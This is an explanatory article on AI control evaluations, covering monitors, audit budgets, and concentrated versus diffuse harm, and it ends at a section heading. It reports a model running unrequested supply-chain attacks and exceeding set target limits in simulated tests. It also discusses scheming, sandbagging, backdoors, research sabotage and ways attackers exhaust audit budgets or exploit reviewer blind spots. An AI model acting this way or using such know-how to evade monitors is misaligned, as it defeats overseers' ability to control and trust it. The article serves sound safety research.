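# Measuring safety in AI control evaluations: concentrated and diffuse harm

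## What a control evaluation measures, and two kinds of harm

An AI control evaluation tests how safe and how useful an AI deployment would be if its model were working against its overseers. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, started the field of AI control with a paper in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, now publishes software for control evaluations, which researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used. Evaluators first assume that the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend while appearing cooperative. They then ask how much harm it could do before somebody stopped it.

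The result of a control evaluation depends on the kind of harm. When a few actions could cause a catastrophe, the evaluators estimate the probability that one gets past the safeguards. When damage builds up over many small actions, they estimate the total damage and compare it with the useful work the model does. To choose between these estimates, a developer has to decide which kind of harm its deployment faces, and this decision is harder than it sounds.

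### Why the evaluators assume a hostile model

The assumption comes from computer security. A security-conscious company can't be sure that none of its employees is compromised, so it designs its systems so that one bad employee can't do much damage. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* applies the same reasoning to models. A developer might watch a model behave well for months and learn little about its goals, because a scheming model would also behave well while it thought someone was checking. It is easier to find out what a model can do. So under the control approach, developers leave the question of the model's goals open and test whether the safeguards would hold if those goals were bad.

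A capable model is "untrusted" if its developer cannot rule out that it is scheming. Control researchers call a weaker model "trusted" if it is too weak to be a plausible schemer, and Redwood researchers gave GPT-4 as an example. A trusted model is often used to monitor the untrusted one.

Two teams play the test as a game. The blue team designs and chooses the safeguards first, and then the red team plays the part of the scheming model. AISI's *Introducing ControlArena*, the October 2025 announcement of its software library, describes a simple case in which an AI coding assistant's main task is to update a company's cloud configuration. In attack mode, the red team explicitly instructs the assistant to also attempt a side task, slipping in changes that weaken the company's security. A monitor, another AI model, gives each piece of work a suspicion score. If the score is too high, the blue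 team's rule is to discard the work and use the trusted model's version. In honest mode, the assistant does the same main tasks under the same safeguards, but without any instruction to sabotage.

No real catastrophe happens in a control evaluation. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes what the red team creates as substitutes for subversive models, and the outcomes these substitutes try to cause as proxies for the real bad outcomes. Someone also has to decide whether a given proxy counts as a catastrophe and how much the red team may know. *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, a talk by an AISI researcher, suggests that an impartial "green team" do this.

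According to Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, the red team may study the kinds of task the model will receive, practise against the monitor and calculate the best rate of attack in advance. It may not see the specific tasks used in the test, so the model has to produce each attack by itself. This restriction keeps the result from being a foregone conclusion. In Redwood's first experiment, some of the sabotaged programs got past every safeguard, and the researchers used the share that did as their estimate of the risk.

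Redwood Research also recommends that evaluators count a catch as a win for the blue team. If the monitor catches the model planting a vulnerability, the developer has proof of a serious problem and a strong reason to shut the model down until the problem can be addressed. The safety score in attack mode is then the probability that the model either does no catastrophic harm or gets caught first. This rule only makes sense if a single catch is convincing evidence of the problem.

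A safety score is of little use on its own, because a developer can get a perfect one by never using the model. Control evaluations therefore also measure usefulness, which is the amount of good work the blue team gets out of the model in honest mode. Redwood Research's *BashArena and Control Setting Design* describes the blue team's job as detecting and preventing the side tasks without hurting an honest model's performance on the main tasks.

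Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff between safety and usefulness. Suppose the untrusted model completes 80 tasks out of 100 and the trusted model completes 40. A blue team that uses only the trusted model is safe but completes half as many tasks. Suppose it instead uses the untrusted model with a monitor that flags 10% of harmless outputs, and the trusted model redoes the flagged tasks. If those tasks are no harder than the rest, honest mode yields 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 tasks, four fewer than without the monitor. Attack mode measures how much safety the monitor adds.

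If the trusted model could complete 78 tasks, using the untrusted model would add only two, which would not justify the risk. The best plan would be to leave the untrusted model out, and the evaluators would learn nothing about monitoring it. AISI's research agenda, *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, therefore recommends main tasks that frontier models do reasonably well and weaker models do much worse.

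The two scores come from different modes because the blue team doesn't know which sort of model it has and must choose one set of safeguards to use in either case.

### A different question from how often models misbehave

A control evaluation estimates how likely a catastrophe is if the model schemes. The overall risk from scheming also depends on how likely the model is to scheme.

P(scheming and catastrophe) = P(scheming) × P(catastrophe | scheming)

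If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model schemes, and its control evaluation gives a 3% chance that a scheming model would cause a catastrophe, the overall risk is 0.3%. The evaluation estimates only the 3%, and that estimate may be too low. Redwood Research guesses that when an evaluation directly measures a risk below 1%, the true risk given scheming is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the red team may have missed the best attack or the model may have hidden its capabilities.

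Propensity, by contrast, is the rate at which a model misbehaves when nobody has told it to. On 28 September 2026, AISI published a propensity test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The model worked on a simulated security exercise while testers watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The assignment did not include any such attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then explicitly limited the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets on the simulated internet.

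These numbers are alarming, but they aren't the result of a control evaluation. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often an attack would have got past them. The 29.2% figure also isn't an estimate of the probability that Astra schemes. The model often asked for permission first, and sometimes took an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as a yes. That looks more like overreach than a plan to deceive its overseers. GPT-5.5's clean record doesn't settle the conditional question either, because a scheming model that noticed signs of a simulation would have a strong reason to score zero. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, since a model that notices such signs may behave differently in the simulation.

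OpenAI's safety overview for Astra contains results of both kinds. When testers instructed the model to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, OpenAI found that models of this class could do so under adversarial conditions. In its alignment evaluations, OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In AISI's simulation, the two models ranked in the opposite order. Both rankings can be correct, because a propensity rate applies only to the situations in which it was measured, and the two sets of tests used different ones.

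Researchers use capability tests to answer a third question, whether a model can do a dangerous thing at all. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff and no human or AI incident response. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

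A control evaluation tries to find out whether it could. Redwood treats the ordinary capability test as a special case of a control evaluation, in which the developer has no safeguards. If the developer restores its security team and the red team has time to plan around it, the capability test becomes a full control evaluation.

### Two kinds of harm

Concentrated harm is a catastrophe that takes only a few bad actions, each of which would be strong evidence of the model's intentions if caught. Diffuse harm is serious damage that takes many bad actions, and catching any one of them gives only weak evidence of intent.

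*Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concentrated threat in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the developer's servers. Its examples of diffuse threats are research sabotage and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. One deliberately poor answer does little harm, but ten thousand of them might ruin a research programme.

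Hebbar (2025), in *Low-stakes Control*, a talk on research sabotage, drew the two properties as the axes of a diagram, which has four corners.

| | One caught action proves a lot | One caught action proves little |
|---|---|---|
| **Few actions needed** | Concentrated harm | Probably hopeless |
| **Many actions needed** | Easy: random audits will find it | Diffuse harm |

If a catastrophe takes hundreds of plainly malicious actions, a reviewer who checks actions at random will soon find one. If it takes only five actions and each looks like an innocent bug, Hebbar thinks the overseers will fail to stop it. Control research mostly works on cases between these extremes, which are hard but might be solvable.

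A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a caught action indicates scheming. It is the probability of seeing the action from a scheming model divided by the probability of seeing it from an honest one. For example, suppose the overseers start with a 10% probability that the model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then catch it planting a backdoor, which we can assume a scheming model is a thousand times more likely to do than an honest one. The odds become 1,000 to 9, and few developers would keep using a model with a probability of scheming above 99%.

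Bugs that look like ordinary mistakes might appear in, say, 5% of an honest model's outputs and 6% of a scheming model's. Catching one bug would then multiply the odds that the model is scheming by 1.2, raising the probability from 10% to just under 12%. Each clean output would lower it slightly. At these rates, the overseers of a scheming model would typically have to review about 6,800 outputs before the probability reached 99%.

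That calculation also assumes that they know the honest rate. If an honest model might also have a bug rate of 6%, counting more bugs won't show whether this model is honest. Hebbar suggests estimating the honest rate from code written by humans or weaker models, but doubts the estimate would be very useful, because each model has its own style and makes its own kinds of mistakes. So the rule that a catch counts as a win works for the backdoor but not for the bugs.

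Sorting real threats into the two kinds takes judgement. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* classes most breaches of a company's internal security rules as concentrated, such as breaking a rule that a monitor always watches the AI agents at work. Sabotaging safety work mostly takes many actions, as does causing harm through side effects, such as persuading employees to disregard safety concerns. A few pieces of work, however, may matter so much that spoiling one would be a disaster. The post argues that a company should find these easy to identify and can review them more closely.

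Research sabotage is the least settled case. In one of Hebbar's scenarios, researchers ask a model for experiment ideas 10,000 times and get a deliberately poor answer every time, which is about as diffuse as harm can be. In the other, the model plants ten bugs in software that all the experiments share, so a handful of actions is enough to do the harm. Hebbar doesn't know which scenario is more realistic, and he thinks there is a good chance that research sabotage belongs in the hopeless corner. AISI notes that reviewers have difficulty telling sabotaged research from incompetent research.

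### Low stakes, and the ways an audit can fail

Hebbar's title uses "low-stakes" for diffuse harm, which is confusing because the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already defined the term. Under Christiano's definition, a situation is low stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little and only average behaviour over long periods counts, where "long" means much longer than the developer needs to gather new data and retrain the model. He also gave a formal version, a bound on the total loss. Christiano pointed out that a low-stakes situation in this sense can still end very badly. For example, a society could deteriorate through many tiny changes if humans understood none of them.

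Christiano's low-stakes condition differs from diffuse harm in two ways. First, it doesn't depend on how much evidence the harm leaves. A thousand blatant thefts of a dollar each would be low stakes, even though any random audit would expose them. Second, it depends on the developer as much as on the model, because what counts as a long period changes with how quickly the developer retrains the model. Diffuse harm usually arises where stakes are low, but the condition also covers easy cases such as the blatant thefts.

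Researchers at Redwood make a further division, based on how the safeguards failed. They start with a random audit. Thorough human review of every action would cost more than the model is worth, so reviewers examine a random sample, perhaps 2% of actions, throughout the deployment. A model that behaves badly only when it is sure it has left training cannot avoid detection indefinitely, because the reviewers check its actions in deployment.

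Such an audit can fail in three ways. In an auditing failure, a reviewer looks at a bad action but doesn't recognise it as bad. In a sampling failure, the bad actions are so few that none of them reaches a reviewer. In a latency failure, a reviewer catches a bad action, but too late to prevent the damage. Latency is the delay between an action and the response to its review. Distinguishing these failures shows whether the safeguards need better reviewers, better selection of what they review, or faster review.

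The same researchers give a numerical example in which a model needs ten bad actions to cause a catastrophe. Each action has a 1/5 chance of landing in the audit sample, and a reviewer who sees a bad action has a 1/4 chance of recognising it. Reviewers therefore have a 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20 chance of catching each action. If the ten are independent, the probability that reviewers catch at least one is 1 − (19/20)¹⁰, or about 40%.

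If recognition were perfect and nothing else changed, the probability would rise to 1 − (4/5)¹⁰, about 89%. If every action were reviewed but recognition stayed at 1/4, it would rise to 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, about 94%. Either change alone would have raised the probability substantially, so this is both an auditing failure and a sampling failure.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that all ten actions use the same trick, and that there is a 1/4 chance that the reviewers know it. They will recognise all ten actions if they know the trick and none otherwise, so the chance that they recognise at least one is only 1/4.

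| Ten bad actions needed | Caught, if reviewers' misses are independent | Caught, if all ten share one blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 sampled, 1/4 recognised | 40% | 22% |
| Perfect recognition, 1/5 sampled | 89% | 89% |
| Every action sampled, 1/4 recognised | 94% | 25% |

With a shared blind spot, reviewing everything barely helps, and a developer that spent its budget on five times as much review would gain only three percentage points. A scheming model that has found something reviewers miss would presumably use it again, so the right-hand column may well be more realistic.

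### Where the definitions strain

In an extreme case of this blind spot, a model breaks into the company's servers in a handful of actions, and the best available reviewers would not recognise the break-in even if it happened a hundred times. This is high stakes by the number of actions. But lowering the stakes, by requiring a hundred such break-ins before anything terrible followed, wouldn't make anyone safer, so Christiano's distinction gives little guidance. In Redwood's terms, the case is plainly a pure auditing failure. It also fits the definition of concentrated harm if "if caught" is read strictly, because a break-in that somebody did recognise would be damning, even though the detection rate is close to zero. An innocent-looking bug, by contrast, is easy to see but is almost no proof of bad intent. Hebbar's diagram puts both in the same column because its second axis is how incriminating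 an action looks to an auditor. They are worth distinguishing because better reviewers would expose the break-in, but might find every bug and still not know whether the model had inserted them deliberately.

Some harm requires several security layers to fail in turn. Redwood Research includes among security breaches cases where the model weakens some safeguards but leaves them in place, and notes that bad behaviour will vary in how concentrated it is. Suppose a model must weaken four layers, with one action for each. Any single change could pass for a careless mistake, but two together look planned. If reviewers sample 1/5 of actions, there is a 59% chance that they see at least one of the four and an 18% chance that they see at least two. Even then, the same reviewer has to see both and connect them. Detection would normally be hopeless with so few actions, each of them weak evidence, but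 here the layers fail one after another. A reviewer who grows suspicious after the second change can still act before the fourth, if the model moves slowly enough and the review is quick.

When many instances of a model act at once, an audit may catch the attack too late to stop it. Suppose 500 copies each take one openly malicious action within the same few minutes. This case falls in the easy corner of Hebbar's diagram because there are many actions and each gives strong evidence. At an audit rate of 2%, about ten of the actions should land in the sample, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 24,000. But if a review takes a day and the attack takes an hour, the attack will be over before the review is finished. The case is therefore easy only if reviews finish in time, which the diagram can't show because it covers only actions and evidence.

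In other cases, a single action would be enough for a catastrophe, but the developer has time to catch it. A commenter on *Prioritizing threats for AI control* gives the example of a model that produces one batch of training data bad enough to make the next generation of models misaligned. The developer has until the next training run to find the bad data, which may be months. A slow, thorough review suits this case very well but would be useless against the 500 copies.

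The number of actions therefore means little unless we also know how many of them the developer reviews and how quickly. Assume that reviewers have a 1/4 chance of recognizing each harmful action they audit, and that their misses are independent. A model that needs ten actions under a 20% audit then gets caught about 40% of the time, and one that needs a hundred actions under a 2% audit gets caught about 39% of the time. Lowering the audit rate makes it more likely that a model can complete even seemingly diffuse harm without being caught, as it can with concentrated harm.

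Delay has a similar effect. If a thousand instances each take one action a minute, they will have taken 120,000 actions by the time a two-hour review produces its first result. Harm that needs 10,000 actions would take them only ten minutes, so the developer couldn't retrain the model in time to interrupt it. If a review took one minute, the developer would have time for several rounds of correction before the harm was complete. Developers often can't say in advance how many actions a disaster would need, so Hebbar wants AI companies to be ready to run both styles of evaluation, even on the same body of research work.

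## Concentrated harm: the probability that a catastrophe gets past a limited audit budget

For concentrated harm, the safety score is the probability that an episode in attack mode ends without an unacceptable outcome when the red team plays its best strategy. An episode is one run of the deployment, from the first task to the last. The evaluators decide beforehand which outcomes count as unacceptable.

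Safety score = minimum over red-team strategies of P(no unacceptable outcome | attack mode)

The formula takes the minimum across strategies because a scheming model would use the one that works best for it. If the red team causes a catastrophe in 20% of episodes with one strategy and in 40% with another, the safety score is 60%. An episode with three catastrophes counts the same as an episode with one, which makes sense if one is already more than the developer can accept.

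*Games for AI Control*, by Griffin, Thomson and colleagues, models Redwood's first control experiment in these terms. An AI coding assistant receives 1,000 programming tasks in sequence, and the red team can have it plant a backdoor in any of its solutions. The trusted model scores how suspicious each solution is, and the blue team then runs the solution, replaces it with the trusted model's version or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer has time to check 20 solutions, or 2% of the total.

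If a backdoored solution runs, the episode ends in catastrophe. If the human reviews it, the episode ends safely, because Griffin and colleagues assume in their main version that the reviewer never misses a backdoor. If the trusted model replaces it, no harm occurs and the assistant moves on to the next task.

### What twenty reviews can catch

Suppose the assistant plants a single backdoor. If the blue team randomly picks its 20 solutions to audit, there is a 98% chance that the backdoored one isn't among them.

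A blue team that reviews the 20 most suspicious solutions will do better if the monitor is better than chance. The chance of a miss is then one minus the detection rate at a 2% audit budget. To measure that rate, evaluators collect suspicion scores in honest mode and find the threshold that only 2% of harmless solutions exceed. They then score backdoored solutions and calculate the share above that threshold.

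Griffin and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the scores from Redwood's experiment. On those curves, the threshold that flags 2% of harmless solutions flags about 51% of backdoored ones. They also considered a hypothetical weaker monitor that gives harmless solutions the same scores but gives backdoored ones lower suspicion scores. At the same threshold, it would flag only about 17% of backdoored solutions.

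| How the blue team picks 20 solutions out of 1,000 | Chance of missing a single backdoor |
|---|---|
| At random | 98% |
| By suspicion, weaker monitor | 83% |
| By suspicion, original monitor | 49% |

To match the original monitor by random review, the humans would have to read about 510 solutions instead of 20. The advantage of random review is that its 2% catch rate doesn't depend on what the backdoor looks like. If a model learned to write backdoors that scored lower than ordinary code, selected review would catch less than 2% of them. Random review would then be the better choice, though it would still miss 98% of them. Almost all of the safety against a single bad action therefore has to come from the monitor's ranking.

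### What happens when the model can try again

When the trusted model replaces a suspicious solution, the assistant loses that backdoor but gets another chance on the next task. Let q be the probability that the blue team catches an attempt, and s the probability that the attempt gets through. In the remaining cases, with probability r = 1 − q − s, the trusted model harmlessly replaces the solution. A catastrophe happens if the first attempt gets through, or if the blue team replaces the first and the second gets through, and so on:

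P(catastrophe) = s + rs + r²s + … = s / (1 − r) = s / (q + s)

With q = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a model that attacks once causes a catastrophe 20% of the time. A model that keeps attacking causes one 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the time. Most of the increase comes early, since the probability is 30% after two attempts and 35% after three.

Only the ratio of s to q matters in the long run. A few other hypothetical safeguards show how misleading the figure for one attempt can be.

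| Caught (q) | Let through (s) | Replaced | Catastrophe, one attempt | Catastrophe, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 2% | 50% |

The blue team in the last row replaces nearly everything, so a single attack rarely works. But it also almost never catches the model, and a model that keeps attacking eventually succeeds half the time. Replacement improves safety only to the extent that reviewers catch the model before one of its attacks succeeds.

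The formula assumes that the model has unlimited attempts and that the audit budget never runs out. With 1,000 tasks, the first assumption introduces little error, even in the last row. The formula also treats attempts as independent. If the model used the same trick every time and the monitor always gave it the same score, every attempt after a replaced one would be replaced too, and the model would gain nothing by repeating it. Independence is therefore a pessimistic assumption here, although it was optimistic for a model that needed ten actions to do any harm. Because a model can change tricks after a failure, the pessimistic assumption seems safer.

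### How false alarms use up the budget

The assumption about the budget is harder to defend. The blue team can't know which 20 solutions will be the most suspicious until all 1,000 have arrived, and by then a backdoor may already be running. So it sets a suspicion threshold in advance and reviews every solution that exceeds it. Harmless solutions sometimes exceed the threshold too, and each one uses up a review.

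With a false alarm rate of 2%, an honest model triggers 20 reviews on average in 1,000 tasks, which is exactly the budget. The number of reviews triggered follows a binomial distribution, so the blue team needs more than 20 in about 44% of honest episodes. Once it has used all 20 reviews, the blue team in Griffin and colleagues' model runs any solution it would otherwise have reviewed.

False alarms can also use up the budget in attack mode, because a model that attacks once still produces 999 harmless solutions. The chance that the budget is gone before the attack is about 9% if the model attacks on a random task and about 53% if it waits for the last one. Griffin and colleagues rule out such waiting by giving the red team no information about how far the episode has progressed, but a real model might well be able to count its tasks.

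A stricter threshold keeps some reviews in reserve but flags fewer backdoors. On the original monitor's curves, lowering the false alarm rate to 1.4% reduces the detection rate from 51% to 46%, ignoring the chance that the audit budget has already run out. With that chance included, the two thresholds compare as follows.

| False alarm rate | Honest episodes that run short | Detection, attack on a random task | Detection, attack on the last task |
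|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44% | 46% | 24% |
| 1.4% | 5% | 46% | 43% |

The stricter threshold is nearly twice as good against an attack at the end, and not noticeably worse against an attack at a random point. Griffin and colleagues, whose red team cannot time its attack, found that a threshold looser than 2% could work better, even though it uses up the audit budget sooner. The best threshold therefore depends on what the evaluators let the red team know.

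### How many tests a claim needs

A developer who wants to claim that the risk is below 0.1% could run many episodes in attack mode and count the catastrophes. If the true probability of a catastrophe were p, the chance of seeing none in n episodes would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the risk. For a bound of 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 episodes without a catastrophe, or three million tasks if each episode has 1,000. If one catastrophe occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 4,700 episodes to make the same claim.

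OpenAI faces a similar limit when measuring how often models misbehave on their own. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying old conversations with a new model and counting its bad responses. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but they don't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and targeted tests for such failures.

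Control evaluators can run far fewer tasks by making the model attack every time. If a model attacks on one task in a hundred, collecting 100 attacks takes about 10,000 tasks, while a red team that instructs the model to attack needs only 100. The evaluators measure how many attacks the monitor flags and how many the trusted model would replace, then use the formula for repeated attempts to calculate the risk over a whole episode.

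A hundred attacks still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the monitor catches 60 of them, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 50% to 69%. With no replacements, the probability of catastrophe could then be from 31% to 50%. Using 400 attacks would roughly halve the width of the detection-rate interval, to between 55% and 65% if the monitor again caught 60%.

Forcing attacks reduces the number of runs an evaluation needs because the evaluators no longer have to wait for rare attacks, but this helps only when the monitor often misses attacks. To show that a monitor misses fewer than one attack in a thousand, the evaluators again need about 3,000 attacks, and the monitor must catch all of them.

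Evaluators can sometimes estimate the risk more precisely by splitting the catastrophe into stages. Suppose an attack must pass three successive safeguards to cause a catastrophe, and each stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. The overall risk is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The evaluators could test each safeguard with 100 attacks that had passed the earlier ones, for 300 trials in all. Their 95% interval for the overall risk would run from roughly 0.04% to 0.3%, whereas 300 complete attempts would most likely produce no catastrophe. The later safeguards must be tested on attacks that passed the earlier ones because attacks that fool one monitor may be unusually good at fooling the next. Multiplying failure rates measured on ordinary attacks would then underestimate the risk.

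*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies the same idea to extremely long and repetitive answers. The method starts with random prompts and keeps the ones that produce the most extreme answers. It then searches for variations of those prompts that produce answers at least as extreme, and repeats the process until the answers reach the target severity. Multiplying the shares of prompts kept in each round gives an estimate of the probability of an answer that severe.

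The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the probability it estimates applies only to the distribution of prompts that the researchers constructed, and they warn against reading it as a rate in deployment. The method also requires a behaviour that comes in degrees. A backdoor either runs or doesn't, so control evaluators would have to find intermediate stages themselves.

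### The threshold rests on a few harmless runs

Uncertainty in the threshold also makes the detection rate uncertain. Suppose evaluators score 500 harmless solutions and set the threshold at the tenth highest score, to flag 2%. The threshold then depends almost entirely on the few highest scores, and another 500 solutions would give a different one. The actual false alarm rate at the chosen threshold could easily be anywhere from 1% to 3.4%. In a deployment of 1,000 tasks, that means an average of 10 to 34 false alarms. With an average of 34, a budget of 20 reviews would run short in almost every episode.

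*Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) illustrates how much the highest harmless scores matter. It tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, with other models as monitors. When Claude Haiku 4.5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full information, successful attacks received an average suspicion score of 63.5 out of 100 and honest runs an average of 4.6. When the researchers hid the agent's written explanations from the monitor, the average for attacks was almost unchanged at 63.3, but the average for honest runs rose to 9.2 and their scores spread out. At a false alarm rate of 3%, the share of attacks that the monitor caught fell from 97% to 75%.

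The choice of monitor had an even larger effect on runs by GPT-5.2. Two monitors, GPT-5.0-mini and Haiku 4.5, gave its attacks similar average scores, 67.0 and 66.5. But Haiku also gave some honest runs scores between 60 and 70. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the researchers had to set the threshold at 69 for Haiku and 26 for GPT-5.0-mini. At a 3% false alarm rate, GPT-5.0-mini caught 78% of the attacks and Haiku caught only 25%.

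If each of the 318 main tasks in this setting is run once in honest mode, about 16 runs lie above the 5% threshold and about three above the 1% threshold. Evaluators who care about small audit budgets therefore need many more harmless runs than attacks. Harmless runs are usually easier to collect, since any ordinary work that resembles the deployment will do.

### Forecasting large deployments from small tests

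No company can test as many queries as it will serve. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a bad answer each time the model responds, rather than recording whether a single answer was bad. A query that fails once in a million answers looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability still helps estimate how bad the worst queries might be.

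Their method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For the most dangerous queries, the theory suggests that this score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the most dangerous query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in a thousand has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The most dangerous query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%, both higher than that of any query in a test of 1,000.

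In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to elicit instructions for making it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes and models.

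Accuracy within a factor of ten is impressive for so little data, but it is a wide margin for a safety claim. A forecast of 0.1% would count as a success if the true figure were 1%. Forecasting too low is the worse mistake for a developer, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

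Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. This can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 63%. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

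In another experiment, closer to the concerns of AI control, the researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice that any prompt would produce, and were off by five percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

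For most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated only the probability of one fixed harmful text, or of a keyword within it, because sampling thousands of complete answers to every query would have taken too much compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer using fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each of those answers. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 50 harmful answers, and each counts as a thousandth, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500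 samples from the original model would probably contain no harmful answers.

This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It resembles forcing attacks in a control evaluation, since both make a rare event common to study it. Control evaluators leave out the final weighting because the safety score is already conditional on the model attacking.

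Angell and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on wording. They had another model rephrase harmful questions, without any attempt at trickery, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question, Phi-4 went from about one harmful answer in a million to 19%. A developer who tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk. The researchers used 30% of the rephrased questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the questions at random, so rewordings of the same question would have ended up in both groups.

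Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, raise another doubt about the 2025 forecasts. Each data point in those forecasts is a different prompt, so the straight line may describe how harmful the prompts in a dataset are more than how a model behaves in a given situation. Their method works on one prompt at a time. They blend the model with a less safe version of itself, measure the failure rate for blends that fail often, and extend the trend to the original model. On one small model, this distinguished prompts that rarely caused failures from prompts that caused none in 100,000 attempts as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs. The trend is an empirical regularity, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

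Jones and colleagues tested increases in scale of up to 1,000 times, and they assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption is a more basic problem for concentrated harm, because a scheming model could behave perfectly on every test query and attack only when it saw something that no test contained. Its elicitation probabilities in the test would all be close to zero, and a line fitted to the ten highest would not predict the attack.

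The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on the theory of alignment, has hoped that estimating very small probabilities might eventually help with this kind of model. ARC's *Low probability estimation in language models* presents the technique as a possible way to mitigate worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, but its experiments covered only outputs of a single token (a word or a fragment of one). Until such methods work on a model that is trying to hide, evaluators have to let a red team choose the attack and measure how often it succeeds.

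### What published evaluations test

Most published control settings are still structured around concentrated harm. According to Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, many studies since Redwood's first experiment have paired a main task with a single harmful side task. Their setting, from October 2026, extends this framework from coding to general computer use. It pairs 318 main tasks with 81 side tasks, such as sending out a private file, and a program checks after every action whether the agent has completed the side task.

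Some of the side tasks would be minor on their own. In one, the agent has to inflate a single figure in a sales spreadsheet, which an honest agent might do by mistake. The researchers therefore stated in the main task that the user needs the records for an audit, and they added similar context wherever a side task would otherwise have been ambiguous. This gives the setting both properties of concentrated harm, since one completed side task is enough to cause the harm and catching it is strong evidence of intent.

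The researchers also measured whether the monitor could react in time. When Haiku 4.5 read complete runs by Sonnet 4.6, it caught 97% of successful attacks at a 3% false alarm rate. When it had to raise the alarm before the harmful action took effect, it caught 71%. At a 1% false alarm rate, the figures were 85% and 49%. For a catastrophe that nobody can undo, the relevant figures are the rates for catching attacks before they take effect. A monitor that scores every step has less context for each decision and more chances to be wrong about an honest run, because one high score anywhere in the run counts as a false alarm. Single honest steps scored 8.2 on average, but the highest score in each honest run averaged 15.6.

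These detection rates are not yet safety scores. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov count only attacks in which the agent completed the side task, so an evaluator would have to multiply the miss rate by the completion rate to get the chance of harm from one attempt. If agents completed 80% of their side tasks and a monitor caught 71% of those in time, that chance would be 0.8 × 0.29 = 23%. The evaluator would still have to account for repeated attempts and a limited number of reviews.

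## Diffuse harm: expected damage set against usefulness

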